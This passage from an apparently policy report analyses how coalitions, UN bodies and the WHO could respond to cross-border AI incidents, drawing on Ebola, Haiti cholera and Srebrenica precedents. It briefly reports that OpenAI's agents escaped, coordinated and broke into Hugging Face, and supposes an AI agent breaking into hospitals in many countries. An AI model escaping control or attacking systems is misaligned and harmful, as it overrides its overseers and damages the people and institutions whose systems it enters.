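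The network's members have run joint tests of AI models, including agents, to find out why different laboratories get different results. The Paris Call gives the network the similar task of making evaluation methods and results easier to compare. Staff who have tested a model would be useful after an incident because they may be able to reproduce what it did. But testing happens on a schedule, and the network has no duty to answer emergency requests.

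Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a standing rapid-response group made up of the institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, and including China. Members would make binding commitments to share incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from an AI system crossed a border.

The proposal grew out of the sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok began producing in large numbers in December 2025. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the offices of the social network X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor demanded changes within five days. Governments had reacted quickly, but each could act only within its own jurisdiction, and the company then blocked such images only where they were illegal.

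The article also recommends agreements between governments that would require a regulator to respond when a counterpart reported a serious AI harm. The regulator would have to do only what its domestic law allowed, and the agreements would set a minimum response that every member could manage. The article argues that governments could put these agreements into effect within months because they would not need a new treaty body.

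A fixed deadline for sharing data would fill one of the largest gaps in the Paris Call. But the institutes rarely own the data, so the network, like the US-China channel, would have little to send unless developers first had to report to their own governments. Each institute would also need someone on duty to read the reports.

Including China would make the group far more useful, since Chinese companies develop some of the most capable open-weight models, but it would also make agreement harder. Details of a recent break-in can show others how to repeat it, and members may hesitate to give those details to a government whose hackers they are investigating. The members could begin by exchanging only the facts a victim needs to protect itself, such as the affected software and the times of the intrusion.

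Britain has made a more modest offer. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other governments the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute to help make advanced models safe. The statement doesn't mention an emergency team, but a government that already works with the institute would know whom to call during an incident.

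### Speed and command

A coalition can decide quickly when the states involved already trust each other. The decision took a week in Liberia and apparently less in Montenegro. Sending people takes longer, and they can't make up for time lost before the request for help. An AI coalition would gain more from agreeing in advance on contacts, legal terms and ways to share logs remotely than from keeping a large team on standby.

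Command is clear when one lead state works for one affected state. Officials know whom to call, and the affected state can refuse a proposal. Command becomes less clear as more states join, because nobody can settle a dispute between two national teams.

In responding to an AI-enabled cyber incident, it would make more sense for a coalition to divide the work by task than by country. The lead states divided the Ebola response by country, which works better for patients in treatment centres than for software that runs everywhere. If one AI agent broke into hospitals in 30 countries, 30 separate missions would each ask the same developer for the same logs. Under a division by task, the developer's home state could deal with the company, one technical team could analyse the agent's methods for everyone, and each affected state could repair its own systems. The members would have to agree on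 these roles beforehand, since no one in a coalition can impose them later.

### Consent and exclusion

Critics object, with good evidence, that coalitions serve their members and keep rivals out. Albania and Montenegro belong to NATO, and Costa Rica is a close partner of the United States. Cyber Command's visits help the host, but Cyber Command also uses them to collect intelligence for Washington. A country without powerful partners could suffer an equally bad attack and receive much less help.

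Leaving out rivals also limits what a coalition can achieve. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that groups of like-minded states are useful for setting norms, but will have limited effect while the main AI cyber powers refuse real constraints. Members could agree on a perfect warning procedure and still be unable to get records from a Chinese developer or arrest a criminal whom Russia protects.

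Defenders of coalitions reply that the affected state's consent supplies a legal basis. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state that validly consents to another state's action can't then call it unlawful, as long as the action stays within the limits of that consent. A foreign team that searches a ministry's network at the government's request is therefore not intruding and doesn't need a Security Council vote.

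A host state's consent can also bring rival states into the same response. During the Ebola epidemic, Liberia hosted American soldiers and a Chinese treatment centre staffed by military doctors, and Cuban doctors worked there and in Guinea and Sierra Leone. Because Liberia decided who could enter the country, no member of the American mission could veto its invitations.

This reply answers the charge of illegality well but the charge of exclusion much less well. Consent allows helpers to come but doesn't oblige them to. A government in an emergency may also accept terms it would normally refuse, such as letting helpers keep copies of its data.

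An affected state also cannot consent on behalf of other states. In the earlier example, Kenya could let Canadian engineers into its hospitals' networks, but it could not authorise them to break into the server in Finland. Finland would have to agree to that or act itself. An attack that uses computers in 20 countries could require 20 such decisions. A coalition that skips them may act faster but loses much of the legitimacy that the affected state's request gave it.

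Consent is most useful when it is specific, so a written request for help should name the systems foreign responders may enter, the data they may take home and the date their permission ends. Governments could prepare most of the wording in advance and fill in the details during an incident.

### Answering to parliaments and courts

Each coalition member answers mainly to its own institutions. British members of parliament questioned ministers about the Ebola response and published their criticism. The US Congress can hold hearings, withhold funding and ask its auditors to investigate. Domestic courts can rule on whether officials had the power to seize a server or search an account. These institutions can impose real consequences, which no international body can do to most coalitions.

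States in a coalition look after their own citizens first. A parliament asks whether a mission was worth the money and whether the country's soldiers came home safely. It has less reason to ask whether the mission reached the right villages or damaged a hospital database abroad, because people harmed there can't vote for its members.

Foreign victims face several obstacles in court. State immunity normally prevents courts in the victim's country from hearing a claim against another state for its official acts. The main American statute for suing the federal government over negligence excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. A separate law, the Foreign Claims Act, allows the US military to pay people abroad for damage caused by its non-combat activities, but American officials decide those claims. British courts have been more open and have awarded damages to Iraqi civilians mistreated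 by British forces. Few victims of a botched software repair would have the money or the lawyers to bring a similar case.

The victim's government could bring a claim on the victim's behalf, but it may not want to accuse an ally whose help it requested and may need again. It can more easily pursue its own officials. After the 2022 attack, for example, Albanian prosecutors sought house arrest for five government employees they accused of failing to protect the systems.

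The Paris Call recognises that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. It mentions the interests of those affected and the need to give AI companies legal certainty, but it creates no fund, court or procedure for claims. It also does not address damage that governments might cause while responding to an incident.

Coalition members could use their assistance agreement to close part of this gap. In it, they could promise to report to the affected state's parliament after the mission, name an office that accepts claims from foreigners, and set aside money to pay those claims. A lead state may fear that such terms would discourage others from joining. But claims arising from routine help are likely to be small, and a hospital would have less reason to refuse foreign engineers if it knew who would pay for their mistakes.

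## Bodies created or mandated by the United Nations

The United Nations has 193 member states, including every country with a leading AI developer. Its Security Council can give orders that bind all of them, whereas a coalition can't give orders to governments outside it. The Council seldom uses this power, and most UN bodies work by persuasion. A UN response also needs a mandate, which can come from the Security Council, the General Assembly or the Secretary-General.

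### What each of them can order

**The Security Council** is the only one of the three that can order states to respond to an emergency. A decision needs nine votes from its 15 members and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). To use its strongest powers, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then require sanctions and other measures short of force (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42). Article 41 mentions interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", so the Council could probably order states to disconnect the servers behind an attack.

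UN Security Council orders apply to companies through national law. In 2004, for example, Resolution 1540 required every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require every state to make its AI developers report dangerous incidents, but each state would still have to write and enforce the rule.

Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto these measures. Russia used its veto in 2017 to end a UN inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto any order against an American company whose AI agents damaged hospitals abroad, and China could do the same for a Chinese company. When the permanent members agree, the Council can act quickly. Seventeen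 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state to freeze terrorists' funds.

**The General Assembly** gives each member one vote, and no member has a veto. It can create and pay for a mission, set up expert panels and make recommendations, but it can't order a state or a company to hand over records or shut down a model. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. By 2 March the Assembly had met in emergency session and demanded, by 141 votes to 5, that Russia withdraw its troops, but Russia did not do so.

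**The Secretary-General** can act soonest because he doesn't need a vote. He can appoint a coordinator, offer to mediate, telephone a chief executive or send staff to a country that agrees to receive them. In 2023 António Guterres created a 39-member advisory body on AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. But he cannot command governments or companies, and the General Assembly must fund anything large. Article 99 of the Charter lets him bring a threat to the Security Council's attention. Guterres did so over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution that followed.

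### The Ebola mission

The UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) was the first UN mission created for a public health crisis. It is the best available evidence of whether the UN can set up an emergency body during a biological emergency.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2014 | The WHO publicly reports the outbreak in Guinea |
| 8 August | The WHO declares an international emergency |
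| 12 August | Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appoints David Nabarro to coordinate the UN's work on Ebola |
| 17 September | Ban tells the Assembly and the Council that he intends to create a mission |
| 18 September | The Council calls the outbreak a threat to international peace and security |
| 19 September | The Assembly welcomes the plan, and Ban sets up the mission |
| End of September | The first staff are at work at the headquarters in Accra, Ghana |
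| 1 December | The mission's first targets fall due |
| 31 July 2015 | The mission closes, and the WHO takes over its work |

The diplomacy took two days once Ban asked, but he did not ask until almost six months after the first public report and 40 days after the WHO's declaration.

The Council's resolution had about 130 co-sponsors, an unusually large number, but it only called on states to lift their travel restrictions on the affected countries and did not invoke Chapter VII. Australia and Canada introduced new visa restrictions for those countries at the end of October.

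The job of the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) was to get the UN's agencies working to one plan and to supply them with aircraft, vehicles and staff in the affected districts. It did not treat patients. Its targets were for responders to be isolating 70% of patients and burying 70% of the dead safely by 1 December 2014. These targets were useful because they gave every agency the same measure of success.

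The office was slow to set up. Anthony Banbury, the mission's first head, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the UN took an average of 213 days to recruit someone. He said he had broken the rules to hire an anthropologist whose advice on burial customs proved invaluable. The mission existed for 315 days, so someone whose recruitment began on the first day and took the average time would have served for about the last third of it.

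#### Who was in charge

Banbury reported to Ban. Nabarro, by then Ban's special envoy, handled strategy and fundraising. The WHO was responsible for the medical side and had its own chain of command to Geneva. In each affected country the mission appointed a crisis manager, who worked alongside a WHO representative and the UN's resident coordinator, the official who normally coordinates its agencies. Liberia also had a UN peacekeeping mission with its own head.

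The UN already had an office, OCHA, that coordinated emergency relief through a system that assigns a lead agency to each kind of work. An expert panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine criticised Ban's decision to bypass it. In July 2015, the WHO's own review panel, led by former Oxfam head Barbara Stocking, recommended against creating a full UN mission for future health emergencies. A third panel, led by former Tanzanian president Jakaya Kikwete, proposed a written line of command, with the head of the WHO reporting to the Secretary-General during a major outbreak.

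UNMEER can be defended on the grounds that the existing arrangements had already failed. The WHO had underestimated the epidemic for months, and a mission with Ban's personal backing could get the attention of presidents and donors. Reviewers generally gave it some credit for this. Nobody knows how many infections the mission prevented, because it arrived at the same time as the American, British and French deployments, and while West Africans were changing their own behaviour.

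The UN followed the reviewers' advice when Ebola spread in eastern Congo in 2018 and 2019. It used its ordinary emergency procedures and appointed one coordinator instead of creating another mission, although the coordinator started almost ten months after the outbreak began.

### Mandates that already exist

#### Help after a biological attack

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Article VII, which no state has ever invoked, commits members to help any member that asks, "if the Security Council decides" that a violation of the treaty has exposed that member to danger.

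A permanent member of the Security Council that carried out an attack, or wanted to protect whoever did, could veto the finding. The article also sets no deadline or minimum amount for assistance and puts nobody in charge of delivering it.

Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention provides for assistance to a member endangered by a violation of the treaty, so it is poorly suited to an attack by an individual using a chatbot. Only states are parties to the treaty, so a private person can't violate it, though a government that failed to prevent the attack may have done so. Members have tried to loosen this requirement at their review conferences. They have agreed that states could send emergency aid while the UN Security Council is still deliberating, and have noted their willingness to help a member attacked with biological weapons "by anyone". These statements are political and do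 not legally bind members.

A government facing a suspicious outbreak would do better to ask the WHO and its partners for help first. It can do so without knowing the cause, whereas a request under Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention amounts to an accusation. Article VII would matter more in later weeks, if doctors and vaccines were short and the government wanted to remind other countries of their promise to assist.

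#### The permanent cyber forum

In July 2025 a UN working group on cyber security ended its four-year term by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism on ICTs (information and communications technologies). The mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of summaries from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. One of the mechanism's thematic groups deals with emerging threats.

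Delegates spent 21 July discussing threats and voluntary norms. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The forum took no action on the break-in, which is understandable because it has no emergency staff and its members decide by consensus.

The forum's most useful contributions are its directory of national contacts and the voluntary norms it inherited. Under one of these norms, which UN members endorsed in 2015, states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under cyberattack. Under another, they should not knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. In the earlier example of the Kenyan hospitals, Kenya could cite both norms when asking Finland to cut off the server. Refusing would embarrass Finland but would not break any law.

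#### The Emergency Platform

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a broader mandate in 2021 and set out the details in March 2023. If a shock hit several countries and sectors at once, the Secretary-General would convene an Emergency Platform, a temporary group of governments, UN agencies, companies and experts. His list of possible shocks included a major cyberattack and the deliberate or accidental release of a biological agent. The Platform would be a set of procedures, with no permanent staff or building.

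The Platform's most important feature was that it would convene automatically in a sufficiently large crisis. Guterres asked the Assembly for standing authority to do this, so that nobody would have to negotiate a mandate as Ban did in 2014. Many governments disliked the proposal. Some feared that the UN would intervene in their affairs without their consent, and others feared that the Platform would duplicate existing agencies or weaken the Security Council.

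World leaders removed the automatic trigger from the Pact for the Future, the declaration they adopted in September 2024. The Pact invites the Secretary-General to draft protocols for emergency platforms and present them to member states for consideration. He must work within his existing authority and respect national consent, and any platform must be temporary. A Secretary-General can invite governments and AI companies to an urgent meeting, as he could before 2021, but they can decline to attend.

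### The UN's work on AI in 2026

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate of September 2026. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

#### In the Security Council

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). The Council's first meeting focused on the safety of advanced AI systems took place on 23 September 2026. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the speakers from outside government as the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

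Several speakers at the UN meeting called for better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of such incidents and a shared way of reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman asked for rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and engineers could share emerging threats. His company had written to Australia about the Medicare breach 13 days earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for international reporting mechanisms.

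Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Anyone planning an emergency team should arrange access to suitable models beforehand, because restrictions on the engineers' own tools may block their work.

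France, which organised the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Security Council's remit. The two leading AI powers disagreed about how to respond. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Given its position, the United States would probably veto any new Council body with power over AI companies.

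The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a study published two weeks before the meeting, had reached a similar conclusion. It finds that a dedicated body would need a consensus among the permanent members that doesn't exist. The study identifies five gaps in the Council's work, of which three matter most for incidents:

- The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI.
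- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible.
- Nobody has worked out when an AI-related danger counts as a threat to the peace under Article 39.

The lack of an identifiable culprit may be a less serious obstacle to Security Council action than it seems. According to the study, the Council's founders designed it for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, which would exclude a stray agent or an outbreak of unknown origin. Yet in 2014 the Council called Ebola a threat to peace and security, although there was no attacker. Article 39 of the UN Charter requires the Council to determine that a threat exists, but doesn't require it to identify who caused the threat first. The remaining obstacles are mostly political.

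The study recommends adapting the Council's existing tools, for example through regular briefings on AI. Some of this has begun. Latvia and Greece have created an informal expert group on emerging threats, which was due to hold its first session in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Latvia's ambassador also said that the Council does not intend to write global rules for AI, which she left to the Assembly. At the Council's open debate on 24 November, Guterres argued that AI companies must answer for their products as the makers of aircraft and medicines do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

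#### Geneva in July

The Assembly's main AI projects are a yearly conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Days earlier, the 40-member panel had warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

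The panel has come closer than any other UN body to examining an AI incident. In September, two months after the event, it published a description of how OpenAI's agents had escaped, coordinated and attacked Hugging Face. That was quick for a scientific committee but too late to help a victim respond. The panel has to rely on what companies and outside investigators publish, because it can't demand their records.

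The AI for Good Global Commission, which Stokel-Walker calls "a commission of the willing", launched in Geneva the same week. Its backers include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. The American and Chinese governments did not join, and critics complained that the organisers had left out academics and civil society.

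The commission's task is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. It might help a poor country afford computers, which would improve the country's defences in the long run. Despite its nickname, it has little in common with a coalition that sends engineers to a country under attack.

#### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes a softer request, for governments to "begin discussions".

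The elements Guterres listed include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* adds that the framework is meant to cover cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to be more open about near misses so that they could learn from one another. None of these accounts mentions emergency teams or an office to coordinate a response.

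*Berliner Zeitung* describes the outcome as a political appeal without firm funding, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The timing is also difficult because Guterres leaves office at the end of December and his successor will have to take up the idea. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, said in July that binding global frameworks were practically unachievable in the current political climate. A voluntary framework is plausible within a year, but not one that would have forced OpenAI to write to Australia sooner.

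The best argument made in Bridgetown for a UN role was that some countries have nowhere else to turn for help. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cited figures from the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A UN service could at least promise to respond when a poor country asks for help, while a coalition may help if its members choose to.

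### Who could act during an incident

The Security Council, the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the contact directory could help in the first days of an incident. The other bodies and processes could contribute only later, or not at all.

| Body or process | What it could do during an incident | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Order states to cut off an attacker or a service | A veto |
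| General Assembly | Meet within days; create and fund a mission | It can't compel anyone |
| Secretary-General | Appoint a coordinator; contact governments and companies; alert the Council | He depends on consent and money |
| Cyber contact directory | Put two governments in touch the same day | Nobody has to reply |
| Article VII | Support a request for help after a biological attack | It needs a Council decision |
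| Emergency platforms under the 2024 Pact | Bring governments and companies together | They add no new authority |
| Global Mechanism on ICTs | Discuss the incident at a later meeting | It has no emergency role |
| Scientific panel | Explain the incident afterwards | It can't demand records |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Nothing | Its mandate is development |
| Bridgetown framework | Nothing yet | Governments have still to write it |

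As with coalitions, how quickly the UN responds depends mostly on how soon somebody asks it to. A mission to stop an AI agent could in principle get its mandate as quickly as UNMEER did, but it would still have to find engineers, sign agreements with the host countries and gain access to a company's logs. In a cyber incident, the UN would therefore be no better at containment than a coalition, though it could help with the weeks of repair. It would have a better chance of containing an epidemic that lasts for months, provided that the Secretary-General acts early.

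The UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) shows how creating a body during an emergency can complicate command. The new body adds another leader, and somebody has to persuade the existing ones to give way. An AI incident would involve the WHO or national cyber teams as well as people who understand the model, so the risk of rival leaders would be greater. The Secretary-General could reduce that risk by deciding now which agency would lead in an outbreak and which in a cyberattack, and by having the UN's AI specialists work for the lead agency. He can do this within the UN without a vote, but he can't put national teams under the agency's orders.

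Guterres argued in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. He noted that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Their governments would accept a UN mission more easily than an American or Chinese one. The same breadth is a disadvantage with the US government. Donald Trump told the Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The UN would need the US government's help most, because most of the companies whose agents misbehaved in 2026 are American, but its legitimacy is weakest with that government.

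### Immunity and the people a mission harms

UN missions can cause outbreaks as well as respond to them. In October 2010, cholera appeared in Haiti downstream from a base for UN peacekeepers from Nepal. There was soon overwhelming evidence that sewage from the base had carried the disease into the river. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill.

About 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in 2011. Its lawyers rejected the claims in February 2013, saying they would require reviewing political and policy matters. The victims then sued in a federal court in New York. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN waives it, but also requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims. The agreement under which the peacekeepers entered Haiti had also provided for a claims commission, which the UN never set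 up.

The victims argued that the UN could not keep its immunity after failing to provide the remedy it owed them. The judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and an appeals court agreed in August 2016, holding that the immunity did not depend on whether the UN had provided a remedy. Ban apologised that December and announced a plan to raise $400 million for Haiti. Donors gave only a small fraction of that amount, and the plan gave victims no right to compensation.

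Immunity prevents a hostile government from using its own courts to paralyse a UN mission or seize its equipment. But if an engineer working for a UN team accidentally erased a hospital's records, the patients would be in the same position as Haiti's cholera victims, because the UN would judge their claim against it.

Victims can sometimes sue the country that sent the staff instead of the UN. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a Bosnian town that the UN had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. A Dutch battalion under UN command had been guarding the town. Relatives of the dead sued both the UN and the Netherlands. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the UN was immune, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this in 2013.

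The case against the Netherlands continued. About 350 of the men had taken refuge inside the Dutch compound, and on 13 July the soldiers made them leave with the other refugees, although they knew by then that the men were in serious danger. In July 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for this. It estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of survival if they had been allowed to stay, so it made the state pay 10% of the relatives' losses.

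The judgment depended on who had effective control of the soldiers at each moment. The UN had control until late on 11 July, so the Netherlands was not liable for what the soldiers did before then. After the town fell, the Dutch government took part in decisions about the evacuation, so the court attributed the soldiers' part in it to the Dutch state.

Under this rule, if a Norwegian engineer on a UN team responding to an AI incident damaged a hospital's network while following the mission's orders, the UN would be responsible but immune from suit. If the Norwegian government had given the orders, the hospital might have a case against Norway. Clearer UN command over its staff therefore leaves fewer courts open to the people they harm, unless the mission sets up a claims commission like the one the UN promised Haiti.

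## Standing authorities: the WHO, the IAEA and the European Union

A standing authority can start work without first agreeing on who leads and who pays. It has staff on duty at all hours, powers that states delegated by treaty, money it can spend without a new appeal, and procedures its staff have practised.

The early response to the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows the benefit of standing authority. Within 72 hours of the government declaring the outbreak on 15 May, the World Health Organization (WHO) had delivered 11.5 tonnes of supplies from Kinshasa and its emergency hubs in Dakar and Nairobi (WHO, 2026). By 20 May its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had approved $3.9 million from a contingency fund. In 2014, by contrast, the UN had to create a mission in the middle of an epidemic.

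The disadvantage of standing authorities is that their hubs and duty officers cost money even in quiet years, when governments are tempted to cut them. The powers delegated to these authorities also vary widely. The WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly advise and coordinate, while the European Union can give some companies orders and fine them.

### The World Health Organization

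#### Declaring an emergency

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The current procedure is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024):

1. The Director-General consults the government of the country where the event is happening.
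2. If they agree that it is an emergency, he asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they haven't agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether it is an emergency at all.
3. The government can present its case to the committee, but it can't postpone the meeting.
4. The Director-General decides, and issues recommendations that expire after three months unless he extends them.

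Neither the government nor the committee can veto a declaration. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the 15 committee members who gave a view were against it. In May 2026 he became the first Director-General to declare an emergency before a committee had met (WHO, 2026). He had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and the committee endorsed his decision two days later.

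A declaration obliges other states to do very little. The regulations define the recommendations as "non-binding advice". The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), for example, advised all countries outside the region to keep their borders open, because closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. A government can impose stricter measures if it has scientific grounds. If the measures delay travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, it must explain them to the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider, but there is no penalty for ignoring the request.

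The declaration is useful mainly because it gets the attention of ministers and donors.

#### Days from first report to declaration

| Emergency | First report | PHEIC declared | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
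| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

The first-report dates mark different kinds of event: the WHO's first public report for West Africa, the government's declaration of an outbreak for eastern Congo, and an alert about an unknown illness for 2026. The second mpox emergency, which the WHO declared on 14 August 2024, is left out because the virus had been circulating in Congo for years and no single report marked the emergency's start.

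Politics caused some of the delay. Emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that senior WHO staff discussed an Ebola declaration in early June 2014 and held back, partly because they feared angering the affected countries. In June 2019, days after Ebola crossed into Uganda, the committee decided for the third time that the Congo outbreak did not meet all the criteria, according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*. It changed its mind a month later, after a case in the city of Goma.

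The 2026 declaration came far sooner, but the virus had already been spreading undetected. The first known patient fell ill around 24 April. An outbreak notice from WHO (2026) refers to a "critical four-week detection gap", although the dates it gives are less than three weeks apart. It also reports that the first 20 samples tested negative at a provincial laboratory, where the standard test was designed for a more common species of Ebola virus. A laboratory in Kinshasa had to identify the actual species. A routine test might similarly miss a deliberately altered virus.

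About six months later, WHO figures showed more than 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths, according to Axadle's *DRC’s Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*. The outbreak with the quickest declaration in the table had become the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. No approved vaccine or treatment exists for this species of the virus, armed groups have attacked health workers, and supplies have not reached some of the places that need them.

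Foreign aid cuts may have slowed detection. Dawn's *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected in Congo* quotes an International Rescue Committee official who says the cuts weakened disease surveillance in eastern Congo. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports that many critics blame American cuts in particular, while others say the WHO took too long to share the notification. Both could be right, and we can't tell from a single outbreak how much each contributed.

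Command was also a problem. Formally, the Congolese government leads the response and the WHO supports it. Yet in August the Director-General's updated recommendations, reproduced in allAfrica's *Second Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), still included a call for a single national plan that would define the role of every ministry and partner.

#### What the 2024 amendments changed

The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Four states had rejected earlier changes, and for any of them that did not also reject these, the amendments took effect a year later. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so, and that needs a faster and broader international response. Tedros found that the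 Ebola epidemic did not qualify.

Each state must now name a national authority to coordinate its work under the treaty. The WHO must try to remove barriers to medicines, vaccines and tests during an emergency. A new financial mechanism is meant to help poorer countries build up laboratories and surveillance. If a state turns down the WHO's help and the risk is great enough, the WHO now "should" tell other countries what it knows; the earlier wording was "may".

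A new committee of states is supposed to encourage compliance, but it cannot punish anyone. States wanted better warnings from one another without giving the WHO the means to compel them.

#### The American withdrawal

The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, saying they threatened its sovereignty. Italy rejected them too. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The regulations can bind countries outside the WHO, but it is unclear whether they still bind the United States.

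The WHO lost its largest government donor when the United States left. The United States had pledged a third of the money for the worldwide mpox response, according to allAfrica's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025). In November 2025 the WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026, so it had to respond to the Ebola epidemic while cutting staff.

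The US withdrawal from the WHO creates a specific problem for responding to an AI-enabled outbreak. If doctors suspected that a chatbot had helped someone make a pathogen, the chatbot's developer would quite likely be American. The WHO has no authority over AI companies, so it would then have to ask for help from the US government, which has chosen to leave the organization.

#### The Pandemic Agreement

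The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, in May 2025. Its most concrete promise is that, during a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, with at least half of that donated. The agreement also states that it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

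No country can sign or ratify the agreement yet. Governments must first finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, and they missed their May 2026 deadline, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Once the annex is finished, the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The dispute is about what a country gets for handing over a dangerous virus. Rich countries want laboratories and companies to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could then trace who had used a sequence to make a vaccine, or hold the company to a promise to share the vaccine (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). Delegates also disagree over what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully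 with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes calm talks in September that ended without consensus.

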